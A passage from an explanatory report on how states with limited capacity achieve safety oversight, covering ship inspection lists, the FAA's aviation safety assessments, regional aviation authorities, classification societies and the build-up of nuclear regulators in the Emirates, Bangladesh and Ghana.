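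A flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than the upper limit, on the white list if it has fewer than the lower limit, and on the grey list otherwise. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 11.7 and 2.3, so a flag with twelve detentions goes on the black list and one with two goes on the white list.

This protects a small fleet from being put on the black list after one or two bad inspections, but it makes the white list hard to reach. With 1,000 inspections, a flag can have 56 detentions, or 5.6 percent, and still be white. With 40 inspections, the lower limit is below zero, so even a flag with no detentions is grey. If the island registered a few well-run ships, it couldn't prove that it supervised them well.

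The colour matters commercially because inspectors use it to decide which ships to visit. A low-risk ship may go two years or more between routine inspections, while inspectors usually visit a high-risk one about every six months. Ships that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to the region's ports.

In the Paris region, about 4 percent of inspections led to a detention in 2022 and 2023, up from about 3 percent in 2019 and 2020. Inspectors choose which ships to visit, and the pandemic disrupted their work, so the increase does not necessarily mean that ships got worse. For the same reasons, 4 percent is not an estimate of the share of the world's ships that are unsafe.

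### The list of states that train seafarers properly

A ship also needs a competent crew, and an inspector can't fully judge a crew's competence in an afternoon. The 1978 convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, set minimum standards, but governments decided for themselves whether they complied. In a major 1995 revision, members required each government to send the IMO details of its laws, courses, examinations and certificates. Panels of independent experts reviewed the documents, and the IMO listed the states that appeared to fully implement the convention.

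The first "white list", published in December 2000, had 71 countries and one associate member. A state that recruited foreign officers could treat a country's place on the list as initial evidence that its certificates were sound. Countries not on the list faced doubts about their seafarers and closer attention from port inspectors. This gave the governments of countries that supplied many of the world's crews a strong reason to submit their documents.

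The weakness was that the panels reviewed paperwork, and a government could describe good training that its colleges didn't provide. The Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of seafarers, was on the first list. When EU inspectors began visiting its colleges in 2006, they found serious problems with training and supervision, some of which lasted for many years. The EU threatened to stop recognising Philippine certificates, but decided in 2023 to keep recognising them after the government made reforms. The IMO's list encouraged countries to submit plausible plans, but the EU had to inspect colleges and threaten to withdraw recognition to change actual training and supervision.

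### Does exclusion improve oversight?

The officials who run these programmes make the boldest claims for them. John Barbagallo, who managed the American one, said in 2010 that it had brought more than 100 countries into compliance, "because the program has teeth". The FAA's own figures seem to contradict this. According to Rosenkrans, it had audited 102 countries by the end of that year, and 22 were in Category 2. The other 80 were in Category 1, but some of them had passed the first time. Barbagallo may have counted partial improvements, or countries that recovered more than once, but he can't have meant that 100 different countries went from failing to passing.

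The decline in failures is a better argument, but the failure rate could have fallen simply because the FAA added countries with good oversight to its assessments. Two-thirds of the authorities in the first round were deficient, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), compared with about 22 percent of those on the list at the end of 2010. The first assessments covered only countries whose airlines were applying for new services, while later ones covered nearly every country with flights to the United States.

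Later lists are even harder to compare. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries whose airlines have no flights or code-shares to the United States and whose authorities have had little contact with the agency for four years. A country that fails the FAA's assessment can therefore leave the list without improving its oversight.

None of these figures comes from a controlled study. Mexico and India are more informative because we can follow the same country before and after a penalty, and both acted quickly. But the FAA also sent experts to Mexico, so we can't tell whether the penalty or the help mattered more to its recovery. Both may have been necessary, since the airlines' losses may have helped Mexico's regulator get the money it needed to hire inspectors.

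The United States has leverage over countries whose airlines serve the American market and almost none over others, so researchers could test the effect of exclusion by comparing the two groups. They could take states with similar ICAO surveillance scores and compare how their scores changed after the FAA began its assessments. If exclusion works, the states with airlines serving the American market should have improved more, especially in surveillance. Wealth would still complicate the comparison, since richer countries are more likely to have flights to the United States.

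Even the prospect of a visit can change what a regulator does. According to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*, the Indian regulator carried out two rounds of inspections focused on Air India and IndiGo before the FAA's November 2026 assessment, and planned a final round covering every airline. The inspectors reported serious problems for the airlines to correct. These inspections are useful, but a regulator that inspects hardest just before a visit may do less afterwards. Mexico's 82 missed inspections suggest this risk is real.

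Exclusion also diverts traffic. In Mexico's case, some passengers probably switched to American airlines, which were better supervised. In shipping, an owner can send a substandard ship to ports that inspect less, or register it under another flag. Regional agreements make this harder, but some regions have far fewer inspectors than others. When Europe bans an airline, people in the airline's home country may have no other way to travel. Exclusion therefore does more to protect people in the market that imposes it than to improve oversight elsewhere.

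### Is exclusion fair?

The most obvious objection is that only powerful states can do this. If the island banned American airlines, it would mostly hurt its own hotels. The United States has also been reluctant to accept the checks it could impose on others. In 1992 a Mexican airline with serious safety problems invited FAA inspectors to observe its flights. The FAA declined. According to the GAO, the FAA was concerned that other governments would want to inspect American airlines in the same way.

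The FAA's defenders usually reply that it applies ICAO's standards, which both countries have accepted, rather than its own. It publishes its checklist and gives a government a chance to respond before a downgrade. It has also failed richer countries and allies, including Israel and Croatia, which were both in Category 2 in December 2010. This is a good answer to the charge that the FAA targets only weak states, but the relationship is still unequal because the United States never has to satisfy the island's inspectors in return.

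Blumenkron also warns that governments could misuse audit results to gain an economic or political advantage, which the principles of ICAO's audit programme forbid. American airlines had something to gain from a long downgrade of Mexico because they could expand there while their rivals could not, but those with Mexican partners lost code-share sales. There is no evidence that the FAA acted for commercial reasons in the Mexican case, and it spent two years helping Mexico to recover.

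Procedure matters because even a temporary freeze can help a competitor. Under a 2022 policy, the FAA froze a country's flights and code-shares as soon as it decided that a reassessment was necessary, before finding that anything was wrong. It suspended this policy in August 2024 (Aviation Week, 2024) and proposed instead to mark the country's rating with an asterisk during the reassessment, which would warn travellers without restricting the country's airlines.

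A third problem is that exclusion has little effect where there is no market to lose. If nobody on the island wants to fly to the United States, the FAA has no reason to visit, and its rating would not affect the island. The promise of access can help, but only if a country has an airline big enough to fly there. Kazakhstan invited scrutiny of its oversight because Air Astana wanted to start flights to the United States, and the FAA assessed the country in September 2026, according to Qazinform's *FAA completes five-day aviation safety assessment in Kazakhstan* (2026).

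Finally, exclusion can hurt the states least able to comply. A country in Category 2 can't earn money from new American routes, and its airlines may find it harder to attract foreign partners. Its government then has less to spend on inspectors. Defenders reply that passengers shouldn't have to accept more risk because a country is poor, and that the FAA offers technical help. Both points are reasonable, but temporary experts can't permanently fill a small authority's vacancies. Six small Eastern Caribbean states have tried to solve this by sharing one aviation authority. They also share its rating, which was Category 2 in April 2025.

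## Can a state borrow the oversight it lacks?

The Eastern Caribbean states borrow oversight by sharing an aviation authority. Other governments borrow it by accepting aircraft designs that a foreign authority has approved, transferring some duties to another state, or letting private companies survey their ships. Accepting a foreign test report for a phone saves the island the cost of a laboratory. Borrowing oversight goes further, because someone else does part of the government's own supervision.

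| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | Who signs | Who answers for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a foreign type certificate | The authority in the country of design, with help from the manufacturer | The manufacturer and that country's taxpayers | The foreign authority for the design, the state of registration for each aircraft | The manufacturer in court, the state of registration for each aircraft it certifies |
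| Regional organisation | Regional inspectors, or inspectors on loan from members | Members, donors and sometimes airlines | Usually the national authority | Each member state |
| Transfer under Article 83 bis | The state where the airline is based | That state and its airline | That state | That state, for the duties it has accepted |
| Classification society | The society's surveyors | The shipowner | The society, on behalf of the flag state | The flag state under the treaties, the society only sometimes in court |

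### Why most states never certify an aircraft design

Before airlines can use a new model of aircraft, the aviation authority in the country of design examines the manufacturer's calculations, oversees tests of the structure and systems, and issues a type certificate if the design meets its requirements. This often takes years and needs specialists in everything from metal fatigue to software. Only a few authorities can do it for large airliners, and almost all other states accept their certificates, sometimes after reviewing the documents.

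The island therefore has much less to do when its airline buys a new aircraft. It registers the aircraft, checks that it matches the approved design and is in good condition, and issues a certificate of airworthiness. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other countries must recognise this certificate if the island's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. If the manufacturer later discovers that a bolt in the tail can crack, the authority that approved the design orders a replacement and informs the island. An inspector on the island must then make sure that the airline has changed the bolt.

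This kind of borrowing usually works well because the certifying authority has its own reasons to be careful. When the United States certifies a Boeing, for example, Americans will fly in it too. Borrowing also costs the island almost nothing. But if the authority makes a mistake, it affects every country that relies on that authority.

Countries that relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX were relying partly on Boeing, probably without knowing how much. The FAA approved the design in 2017 but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities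 found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and that there were signs Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the checking.

Normally, other authorities wait for the country of design to act on a fault. This time China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and most of the world followed within two days, with the United States among the last. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020. The European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 2023.

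Only large authorities could do such a review, but small ones benefited from it. The island could ground the aircraft without understanding the software, then wait for approval from both Europe and the FAA. Comparing two authorities' conclusions takes far fewer engineers than certifying an aircraft. But every extra review takes time and money, and a government could use one to protect its own manufacturer.

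The island would have little legal recourse against a careless certifier. The families of those killed in the MAX accidents could sue Boeing, which also agreed in 2021 to pay more than US$2.5 billion to settle an American criminal charge. But the American government is very hard to sue over a type certificate, because in 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying a Boeing 707 that caught fire in flight. After the MAX accidents, Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do its certification work, which helps every country that accepts American certificates.

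### Three ways to share an aviation authority

A foreign type certificate doesn't show whether the island's airline maintains its aircraft or trains its pilots. The island needs inspectors to check this, and it can share them with its neighbours through a regional safety oversight organisation. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2013) recommends these organisations to states that lack the resources to supervise aviation on their own. Thirteen of them covered more than 130 states by 2018, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *Strengthening Regional Safety Oversight Organizations (RSOOs)* (2018), a paper the organisations submitted jointly to an ICAO conference.

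They differ greatly in what they do. ICAO distinguishes three levels: giving advice and coordinating members' work, helping with practical tasks such as inspections, and issuing rules or certificates on members' behalf. The Eastern Caribbean, East African and Pacific organisations show the range:

| | Eastern Caribbean (ECCAA) | East Africa (CASSOA) | Pacific (PASO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2004 | 2007 | 2007 |
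| Members | Six independent states, plus some British territories | Eight states | Ten island states |
| Main work | Licensing, certification and inspection | Model rules, training and coordination | Advice and some inspections |
| Who issues certificates | The regional authority | National authorities | National authorities |
| Funding | Member governments and fees | Member governments and donors | Member governments, fees and donors |

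The Eastern Caribbean authority has the most power. McPhail (2017), in *The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority*, a presentation to an ICAO forum, explains that no single member could support an authority on its own. By his figures, the six independent states have about 585,000 people in total, and St Kitts and Nevis has only 46,000. Together, the states have enough aircraft and pilots to keep specialist inspectors busy. McPhail also sees an advantage in the inspectors' freedom from political direction, which should make it easier to penalise an airline that a minister wants to protect.

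The authority's director general issues licences and certificates for all the participating states under the founding agreement, which appears in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2021). Each state still has to pass its own legislation and find its share of the money. The Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2021), for example, gave the agreement the force of law and provided for Grenada's payments to come from funds that Parliament approves.

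The need for national legislation has been a persistent problem. In 2017 McPhail listed the lack of a single legal framework and the approval of regulations among the authority's difficulties. The FAA reviewed the authority in 2019 and made fourteen recommendations, according to a *Communiqué* (2020) from the OECS, the regional body to which the states belong. In 2020 the FAA downgraded all six states to Category 2. Two years later their governments signed a declaration of intent to harmonise their laws and give the authority more power, according to Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022). In March 2025 they were still trying to regain Category 1, and success depended on legislation across seven destinations, according to Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (2025).

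States that share an authority also share the penalty when it is downgraded. According to the press release in Searchlight, some members were up to standard when the FAA downgraded them, but others were well below it. The better-prepared states lost their rating because of their neighbours. Montserrat, which has fewer than 5,000 people, belongs to the same regional body but kept Category 1 because, as ch-aviation explains, it is a British territory under the United Kingdom's aviation authority. It borrows oversight from a large, well-staffed authority, while the six independent states pool their own limited resources. An independent state can't easily copy this, because the United Kingdom is already legally responsible for Montserrat but would have to agree to take on another country.

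The Eastern Caribbean authority has improved since the downgrade. A paper for an ICAO meeting reports that the authority's audit score rose significantly after a validation mission in November 2023. In May 2024 its scores in airworthiness, personnel licensing and flight operations were above the average for North America, Central America and the Caribbean, according to the St Vincent Times. The FAA assesses these same three subjects, but an above-average score isn't enough for Category 1 if one critical element is unmet. Pooling inspectors doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, since the authority was already fifteen years old when the FAA downgraded its members. The downgrade may have helped, but other pressures and assistance could also explain the improvement.

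The East African agency leaves much more to its members. According to *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025), a draft report by EU-funded consultants, it writes model laws, regulations and manuals, which the national authorities then have to adopt. It has also created shared computer systems and a common examination system for aviation personnel. Kenya and Burundi can therefore use the same exam questions, but each still certifies its own airlines. National procedures often delay adoption of the common rules, and the agency can't force a government to adopt them faster.

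The Pacific office, PASO, does more of the practical work. It delivered 568 days of regulatory oversight in 2024, an average of about 57 days for each of its ten members. If a full-time inspector works about 220 days a year, each member got roughly a quarter of an inspector's time. That could be enough for an island with one small airline, but one inspector can't be an expert on aircraft engines, pilot licences, runways and security.

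Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* gives earlier totals of 519 audit workdays in 2019, 239 in 2020 and 683 in 2021. A trend is hard to see in these numbers, partly because PASO may have changed how it counts. In the record year of 2021, many Pacific borders were closed and PASO was still looking forward to resuming visits, so inspectors probably did much of the work remotely.

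We can't compare most members' audit results before and after they joined. Five of the six states that ICAO had never audited by the end of 2024 belong to one of the three organisations. Niue, a PASO member, also has no score because it does not belong to ICAO. In a roadmap for small Pacific island states, ICAO (2026) reports that Papua New Guinea and Fiji (which is not a PASO member) have made significant progress, but that most of the others remain below the global average.

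African scores have risen over the past decade, and Konzali and colleagues partly credit regional organisations. But donors, ICAO and individual governments were running their own programmes at the same time, often with little coordination, so the rise can't show how much the regional organisations contributed.

### Why regional organisations run short of money and power

ICAO evaluated the regional organisations in November 2017. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee, ICAO found problems with their legal framework, structure and technical resources, funding, and management. At a forum earlier that year, an ICAO speaker had warned that setting up a regional organisation does not guarantee effective oversight. Most of these organisations struggled to find lasting funding, and therefore to recruit qualified staff.

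Konzali and colleagues found the same problems in Africa more than seven years later. The Central African agency asks each of its six members for €100,000 a year, but only two pay. The Southern African organisation has one expert in most of the subjects it covers, so its work in a subject may stop when that person resigns. Late payments reduce the East African agency's oversight work. In 2023 the region's leaders proposed that members split 65 percent of the agency's budget equally and the rest according to GDP per capita. With eight members, even the poorest would owe more than 8 percent of the budget.

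The same governments have trouble paying other regional bills. In 2024–25 South Sudan paid 7 percent of its contribution to the East African Community's main budget and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14 percent, according to The Standard's *How East African Community's expansion has triggered financial troubles*. The aviation agency has a separate budget, so these figures don't show what it received, but they suggest it competes with many other demands for money.

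A small charge on each international ticket would be a more reliable source of funding than annual contributions. The West African organisation BAGASOO planned to introduce one in 2012, but its members never did. Ministers in Southern Africa rejected a similar charge because flying was already expensive there. In Central America, the regional agency gets some of its money from the income of the air navigation corporation it belongs to, according to ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025).

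An inspectorate funded by the industry it inspects can have a conflict of interest. AAMAC, an organisation of mostly French-speaking African states, inspects ASECNA, which provides air traffic control across much of the region. In practice, ASECNA supplies most of AAMAC's money. The consultants mainly worry that this funding won't last. A more serious problem is that inspectors may be reluctant to report faults at the organisation that pays their salaries.

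Members also hesitate to give up authority. Konzali and colleagues observe that governments welcome free workshops and training, but treat the regional organisation as a service centre to use when they want something. They don't always invite its experts to inspections or adopt the rules they helped to write. The Democratic Republic of the Congo belongs to both the East and Southern African organisations, which use different rules, and has no plan to choose between them.

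Chayes and Chayes would probably blame much of this on small budgets and slow parliaments. Downs and his colleagues would point out that each government benefits when its neighbours pay, and that almost nothing happens to one that doesn't pay. The unpaid contributions fit both explanations. But the unused passenger charges suggest that incentives matter, because governments chose not to collect money that airlines and passengers would have paid.

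### When one state hands its duties to another

Airlines often lease aircraft from foreign companies. Suppose the island's airline leases one that remains on Ireland's register. Irish officials are then responsible for its airworthiness and for recognising its pilots' licences, even if the aircraft never lands in Ireland.

Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, in force since 1997, lets the two governments change this by transferring certain duties from the state of registration to the state where the airline is based. They can transfer some or all of the duties concerning the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness certificates and crew licences. Other parties to the article must accept the change once the governments have notified them directly or registered the agreement with ICAO. The aircraft carries a summary of the agreement so that an airport inspector can see which authority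 to call.

Unlike the other arrangements, Article 83 bis transfers responsibility, so if Ireland hands over the airworthiness duties, it is no longer responsible for them. The island's inspectors do the work, its authority signs the certificate, and the airline usually pays a fee towards the cost.

But the article moves duties towards the airline's home state, which may have fewer inspectors than the state of registration. With nine aviation staff, the island would be better off leaving airworthiness with Ireland and taking only the duties its staff can handle, such as crew licences. Ireland should also refuse to transfer duties that the island can't carry out. The article helps a limited-capacity state most when an airline in a better-staffed country operates aircraft that the state has registered.

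An agreement can also fail when circumstances change. In early 2022 Russian airlines operated more than 700 aircraft registered in Bermuda, a British territory. Russia had taken over some duties for these aircraft, while Bermuda remained responsible for their airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions cut the airlines off from parts and foreign support. Bermuda could no longer be confident that the aircraft were safe, so it suspended their certificates. Russia put many of them on its own register and kept flying them. Bermuda had plenty of competent staff, but it needed Russia's cooperation to know what condition the aircraft were in.

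### When the shipowner pays the inspector

Shipping has relied on private inspectors for much longer than aviation has. Classification societies began in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when insurers wanted to know which ships were likely to sink. Societies such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas wrote rules for hulls and machinery, inspected ships and published ratings. Governments later authorised them to carry out the surveys that safety treaties require.

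A flag state with no surveyors can therefore supervise a large fleet, at least on paper. A Greek company might register a tanker in Liberia and hire a Norwegian classification society to survey it in Singapore. The society's surveyor checks the hull, lifeboats and fire equipment, then issues the safety certificates on Liberia's behalf. The company pays the society for the survey and pays Liberia registration fees and taxes on the ship, which may never visit the country.

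This made it much easier for open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, to grow. Owners often choose them for their low taxes, simple procedures and freedom to hire foreign crews. Panama built up its registry from the 1920s, and Liberia opened its own in 1948. A company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry today. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together now register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage, far more than their own inspectors could survey.

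Both societies and flag states have a conflict of interest. A society that demands expensive repairs may lose the customer to a less demanding one, and a flag state that insists on strict surveys may lose the ship to another register. Societies have reasons to resist this pressure, because insurers and cargo owners avoid ships with certificates they don't trust. But a lax society loses that trust slowly, and the owner of an old tanker may care more about passing the next survey than about the society's reputation.

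The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. It flew Malta's flag, and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted RINA, the ship's owner and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. That year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping over the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank off Spain in 2002. A coastal state harmed by a bad survey therefore can't count on recovering its losses from the classification society.

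New rules have tried to make the societies more careful:

- Major societies agreed that an owner who changes society must first complete any overdue repairs that the old one demanded.
- The European Union inspects the societies its members use, and can fine them or withdraw their recognition. Its rules also require contracts to make a society compensate a government that has to pay damages because of the society's negligence, up to an agreed limit.
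- The IMO's code for these organisations, compulsory since 2015, sets requirements for their independence, staff and quality control, and requires flag states to monitor them.
- Port inspectors record detentions that they attribute to a society's poor survey, and European ports publish each society's results.

Open registries can have good ships. Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas have spent many years on the Paris group's white list, while some traditional flags have done worse. A large registry earns enough in fees to hire experts who check the societies' work, and it loses business if ports keep detaining its ships. The island might register a few foreign-owned ships for extra income, but it wouldn't earn enough to hire such experts. It could then attract owners whom the better registries have rejected.

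Having the shipowner pay the surveyor is therefore less of a problem when someone else regularly checks the surveyor's work. Port inspectors do much of this checking, even when the flag state does nothing.

### What a state still has to do itself

Except where Article 83 bis applies, a state that delegates its oversight stays responsible for it. Ratajczyk's study of regional aviation bodies describes this as delegating the "exercise" of safety functions. ICAO's 2026 roadmap gives the example of a Pacific state that asks PASO to check for tall buildings or trees near its runways. The state is still responsible for keeping the flight path clear. The main shipping safety treaty likewise makes the flag state guarantee that a classification society's surveys are complete and efficient.

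The state therefore has to supervise its delegate. ICAO audits this as part of surveillance, the seventh critical element. A government needs a law that allows it to delegate, a written agreement that lists the tasks, and an official who reads the reports and occasionally joins an inspection. Konzali and colleagues found that several African organisations inspect airlines at a government's request without an agreement that specifies their tasks. If an inspection then misses a dangerous fault, each side can say that the other was supposed to look for it.

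The delegate also needs the same information as the government. ICAO recently amended its rules on obstacles near airports and ran a workshop on the changes. A Pacific state could have asked PASO to apply them, but PASO had no automatic right to the information that ICAO gives its member states. In May 2025 ICAO agreed that it could invite PASO to suitable meetings. ICAO's roadmap warns that this may not help much, because PASO is as short of money and staff as most of its members and may be unable to attend.

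The roadmap still treats a stronger PASO as the most practical solution for these states, most of which probably can't sustain a full set of specialists. Strengthening it would cost about US$13 million from 2026 to 2030, nearly half of it for a regional training centre. The plan also depends on governments ratifying an amended treaty, and too few had done so by September 2026. For accident investigation, ICAO recommends that states first pass the necessary laws and sign agreements with foreign investigators, and consider a regional organisation only later.

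Delegating inspections also doesn't replace the power to act on a bad report. Suppose a regional inspector finds on a Friday that the island's only airline has skipped several engine checks. Unless the island has given the regional organisation the power to suspend the airline's certificate, an official on the island has to understand the finding, call the minister and stop Saturday's flights.

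## How do newcomers to nuclear power build capacity before they start?

Most states already had airlines when ICAO's compulsory audits began, so their authorities had to improve while aircraft were flying. By contrast, a country new to nuclear power usually has ten to fifteen years between first seriously considering it and starting up its first reactor, according to the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). In that time, it can pass laws, train inspectors and learn to assess a reactor design before any fuel arrives. The IAEA offers advice and reviews at each stage, but a government can build a reactor without following the advice.

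### When the IAEA's safety standards are binding

Countries use the IAEA's more than 200 safety standards in different ways, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. Britain has used them to check its regulator's own principles for assessing safety, while other governments copy them into law.

By themselves, the standards bind only the IAEA's own operations and those it assists. An independent regulator on the IAEA's staff oversees its laboratories, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. According to the IAEA, a state that receives technical assistance or help with a reactor project must sign an agreement to apply the standards to that operation.

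If the island's hospital receives a radiotherapy machine through the IAEA, the island must apply the standards to it, with thick walls around the treatment room, dose records for the staff, and a plan for the radioactive source once it is too weak to use. The agreement doesn't cover a similar machine that a private clinic buys directly from a manufacturer.

In the 1990s the Agency realised that many of the states it was helping lacked the radiation laws and inspectors to keep such promises. It responded mainly with a large programme to help them set up regulators and register radiation sources. So the condition led to capacity building more than to punishment, and a country that wanted medical equipment had some reason to cooperate.

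The condition matters much less for nuclear power. Ghana received a small research reactor from China in 1994 under an agreement that included the IAEA, but large power reactors normally come directly from a supplier country, so the IAEA has to rely on persuasion.

### Three phases and nineteen issues

The IAEA's Milestones approach, first published in 2007, divides the work of starting a nuclear power programme into three phases. In phase 1, a country studies what nuclear power would cost and require, until the government knows enough to decide whether to go ahead. In phase 2, it sets up an independent regulator and a company to own the plant, and prepares to invite bids or negotiate a contract. In phase 3, it signs the contract, builds the plant and gets ready to run it.

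At each stage the country works on the same nineteen issues, including law, money, staff, emergency planning, radioactive waste, security and public support. The electricity grid is another, because a small grid may not cope when a large reactor suddenly shuts down.

By the end of phase 2, the regulator should be able to license and inspect a plant. The IAEA accepts that the regulator may need substantial help from consultants or from a foreign regulator that has licensed a similar plant. Most newcomers buy a design that an experienced country has already licensed, so they can reuse much of that country's assessment, as small aviation authorities do with type certificates. By the end of phase 3, the regulator should be able to inspect the running plant and enforce its own rules.

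### How outsiders review a newcomer

Two kinds of IAEA mission and one treaty give outsiders a chance to examine a country's preparations:

| | Readiness review (INIR) | Regulator review (IRRS) | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All nineteen issues | The regulator, and the laws and government behind it | Each member's report on how it meets the treaty |
| Reviewers | IAEA staff and foreign experts, in the country | Mostly senior foreign regulators, in the country | Other member governments, at a meeting in Vienna |
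| Timing | When the government asks | When the government asks | Normally every three years |
| Power to stop a project | None | None | None |

A readiness review begins with a government self-assessment eight to twelve months before the main visit. A team of eight to eleven people then interviews officials and writes recommendations. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, some governments have claimed to meet a condition without giving evidence, and others have cited laws as proof throughout. A law may define the regulator's duties, but the IAEA also wants to see recruitment, training and a working management system. ICAO finds the same gap between legal force and implementation in aviation.

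A regulator review looks much more closely at how one authority licenses, inspects and punishes operators. It produces no score, and the IAEA tells readers not to compare countries by how many recommendations they receive. That is sensible, because a team may write more recommendations for a country that shows it more of its work. But it also means nobody can rank nuclear regulators the way they can rank aviation authorities.

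The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the only one of the three that creates legal duties. Its members must give their regulators enough authority, money and staff, and keep them effectively separate from organisations that promote nuclear power. Governments read each other's reports, send written questions and discuss the answers, but no inspector visits to check whether a report is true.

### The Emirates hired its regulators

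The United Arab Emirates published its nuclear policy in 2008 and set up a regulator, FANR, in 2009. The country had very few nuclear specialists but plenty of money, so it recruited specialists from abroad. FANR's first head, William Travers, had held the top staff job at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His successor, Christer Viktorsson, had worked for the Swedish regulator and the IAEA.

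In December 2009 the Emirates ordered four reactors from a group of companies led by KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled electricity company. South Korea was already building the same model at Shin-Kori, which became the reference plant, meaning a plant of the same design that another regulator has already assessed. FANR, the Emirati nuclear regulator, could use the Korean assessment and concentrate on the differences, such as the Gulf's dust and warmer seawater.

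The reference plant, Shin-Kori 3, was less helpful than the Emirates had hoped. In 2013 a scandal over forged safety certificates spread through the Korean nuclear industry, and the plant's builders had to replace cables that failed a test. The plant didn't enter commercial operation until December 2016, which left the Emirates less time to learn from a running reactor.

The Emirates' first reactor, at Barakah, was due to start in 2017. Builders had largely finished it by 2018, but the operating company needed more time to train its staff. FANR granted the operating licence only in February 2020, after a five-year review and more than 185 inspections. By then the regulator had roughly 250 staff, about two-thirds of them Emirati.

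A two-year delay in starting a finished reactor because its operators aren't yet trained is good evidence that oversight is working. The evidence is imperfect because the operator announced the delays itself, and FANR never had to refuse a licence in public.

### Bangladesh chose its supplier early

Bangladesh first considered nuclear power in the 1960s and revived the idea around 2000. In November 2011 it signed an agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, for two reactors at Rooppur, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Bangladesh progresses towards nuclear power*. A readiness mission that month made 50 recommendations and 20 suggestions.

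The two countries' dates show where their preparations differed:

| | United Arab Emirates | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator set up | 2009 | 2013 |
| Main agreement with the supplier | December 2009 | November 2011 |
| First readiness review | 2011 | 2011 |
| First full review of the regulator | 2011 | 2022 |
| Construction began | 2012 | 2017 |
| First power to the grid | August 2020 | November 2026 |

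Bangladesh acted on the 2011 mission by passing a law in 2012 that created a separate regulator, BAERA, and took regulation away from the commission that would own the plant. According to the IAEA, a follow-up team in May 2016 found that the country had acted on most of the recommendations but still had considerable work to do. The team wanted BAERA to have more legal authority, independence, competence and money.

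Many of these problems remained six years later. Bangladesh asked for a review of its regulator in October 2017, just before construction began, but the visit took place only in late 2022, after two postponements. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) describes what the fifteen foreign regulators and six IAEA staff found:

- BAERA belonged to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was also responsible for delivering the Rooppur plant. The reviewers thought this could compromise its decisions in future, and judged that it did not meet the IAEA's requirement for independence.
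- The main safety rules dated from 1997. BAERA had drafted new regulations in line with current IAEA standards, but none was in force.
- BAERA needed a plan to ensure that it had enough trained and qualified staff.

Bangladesh was building its first nuclear plant under rules it had written fifteen years before it had a separate regulator. The reviewers found strong political support for the regulator, BAERA, and the government had fully approved its budgets. They also praised how BAERA handled the soil under the plant, which the builders had to strengthen against earthquakes. BAERA assembled Bangladeshi and foreign experts, considered their advice, and made the owner take core samples and monitor the ground over the long term. A regulator with few specialists of its own can therefore still impose conditions on a plant's owner.

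Rooppur's first reactor started a controlled nuclear reaction on 11 October 2026 and first supplied power to the grid on 17 November, reaching 350 megawatts that afternoon. BAERA must approve the results before the next trials begin, according to *Rooppur nuclear plant feeds national grid for first time* (2026). The first reactor is expected to be fully operational in 2027 and the second in 2028, according to Arab News' *Bangladesh connects its first nuclear power plant to national grid*.

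BAERA had reviewed a long series of tests by August. The first phase alone involved 2,046, according to Prothom Alo's *Rooppur enters final stage of power generation, when will commercial operation begin*. These approvals show that BAERA has a procedure and uses it, but rejecting a test result against the ministry's wishes would be much better evidence of independence.

### Why Ghana is still preparing

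Ghana has followed the IAEA's sequence more closely and has no reactor under construction. It had its first readiness mission in 2017 and a follow-up in 2019, and it entered phase 2 in August 2022. News Ghana's *Ghana Races to Close Phase Two Before the Construction Clock Starts* reports that officials have given up on starting a plant by 2030. The director of Ghana's Nuclear Power Institute blamed a shortage of money and competition from other national priorities.

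In November 2026 Ghana's government committed US$200 million to a 24-month readiness programme, according to Business Day Ghana's *Ghana Commits US$200m to Nuclear Power Ambition, targets EPCF deal by 2028* (2026). The government wants a contract for construction and finance by December 2028. Earlier in the year officials had hoped to begin construction in 2028, which now looks very unlikely.

Waiting has left Ghana with a choice of suppliers. Companies from France, the United States, China, South Korea and Russia have made offers, which gives Ghana more bargaining power than Bangladesh had in 2011. The United States is also helping with a regional training centre in Accra, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana is ready for nuclear power adoption*. But training has to continue until there is a plant to work in, or the people Ghana trains may take jobs elsewhere.

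### What suppliers provided, and what newcomers now depend on

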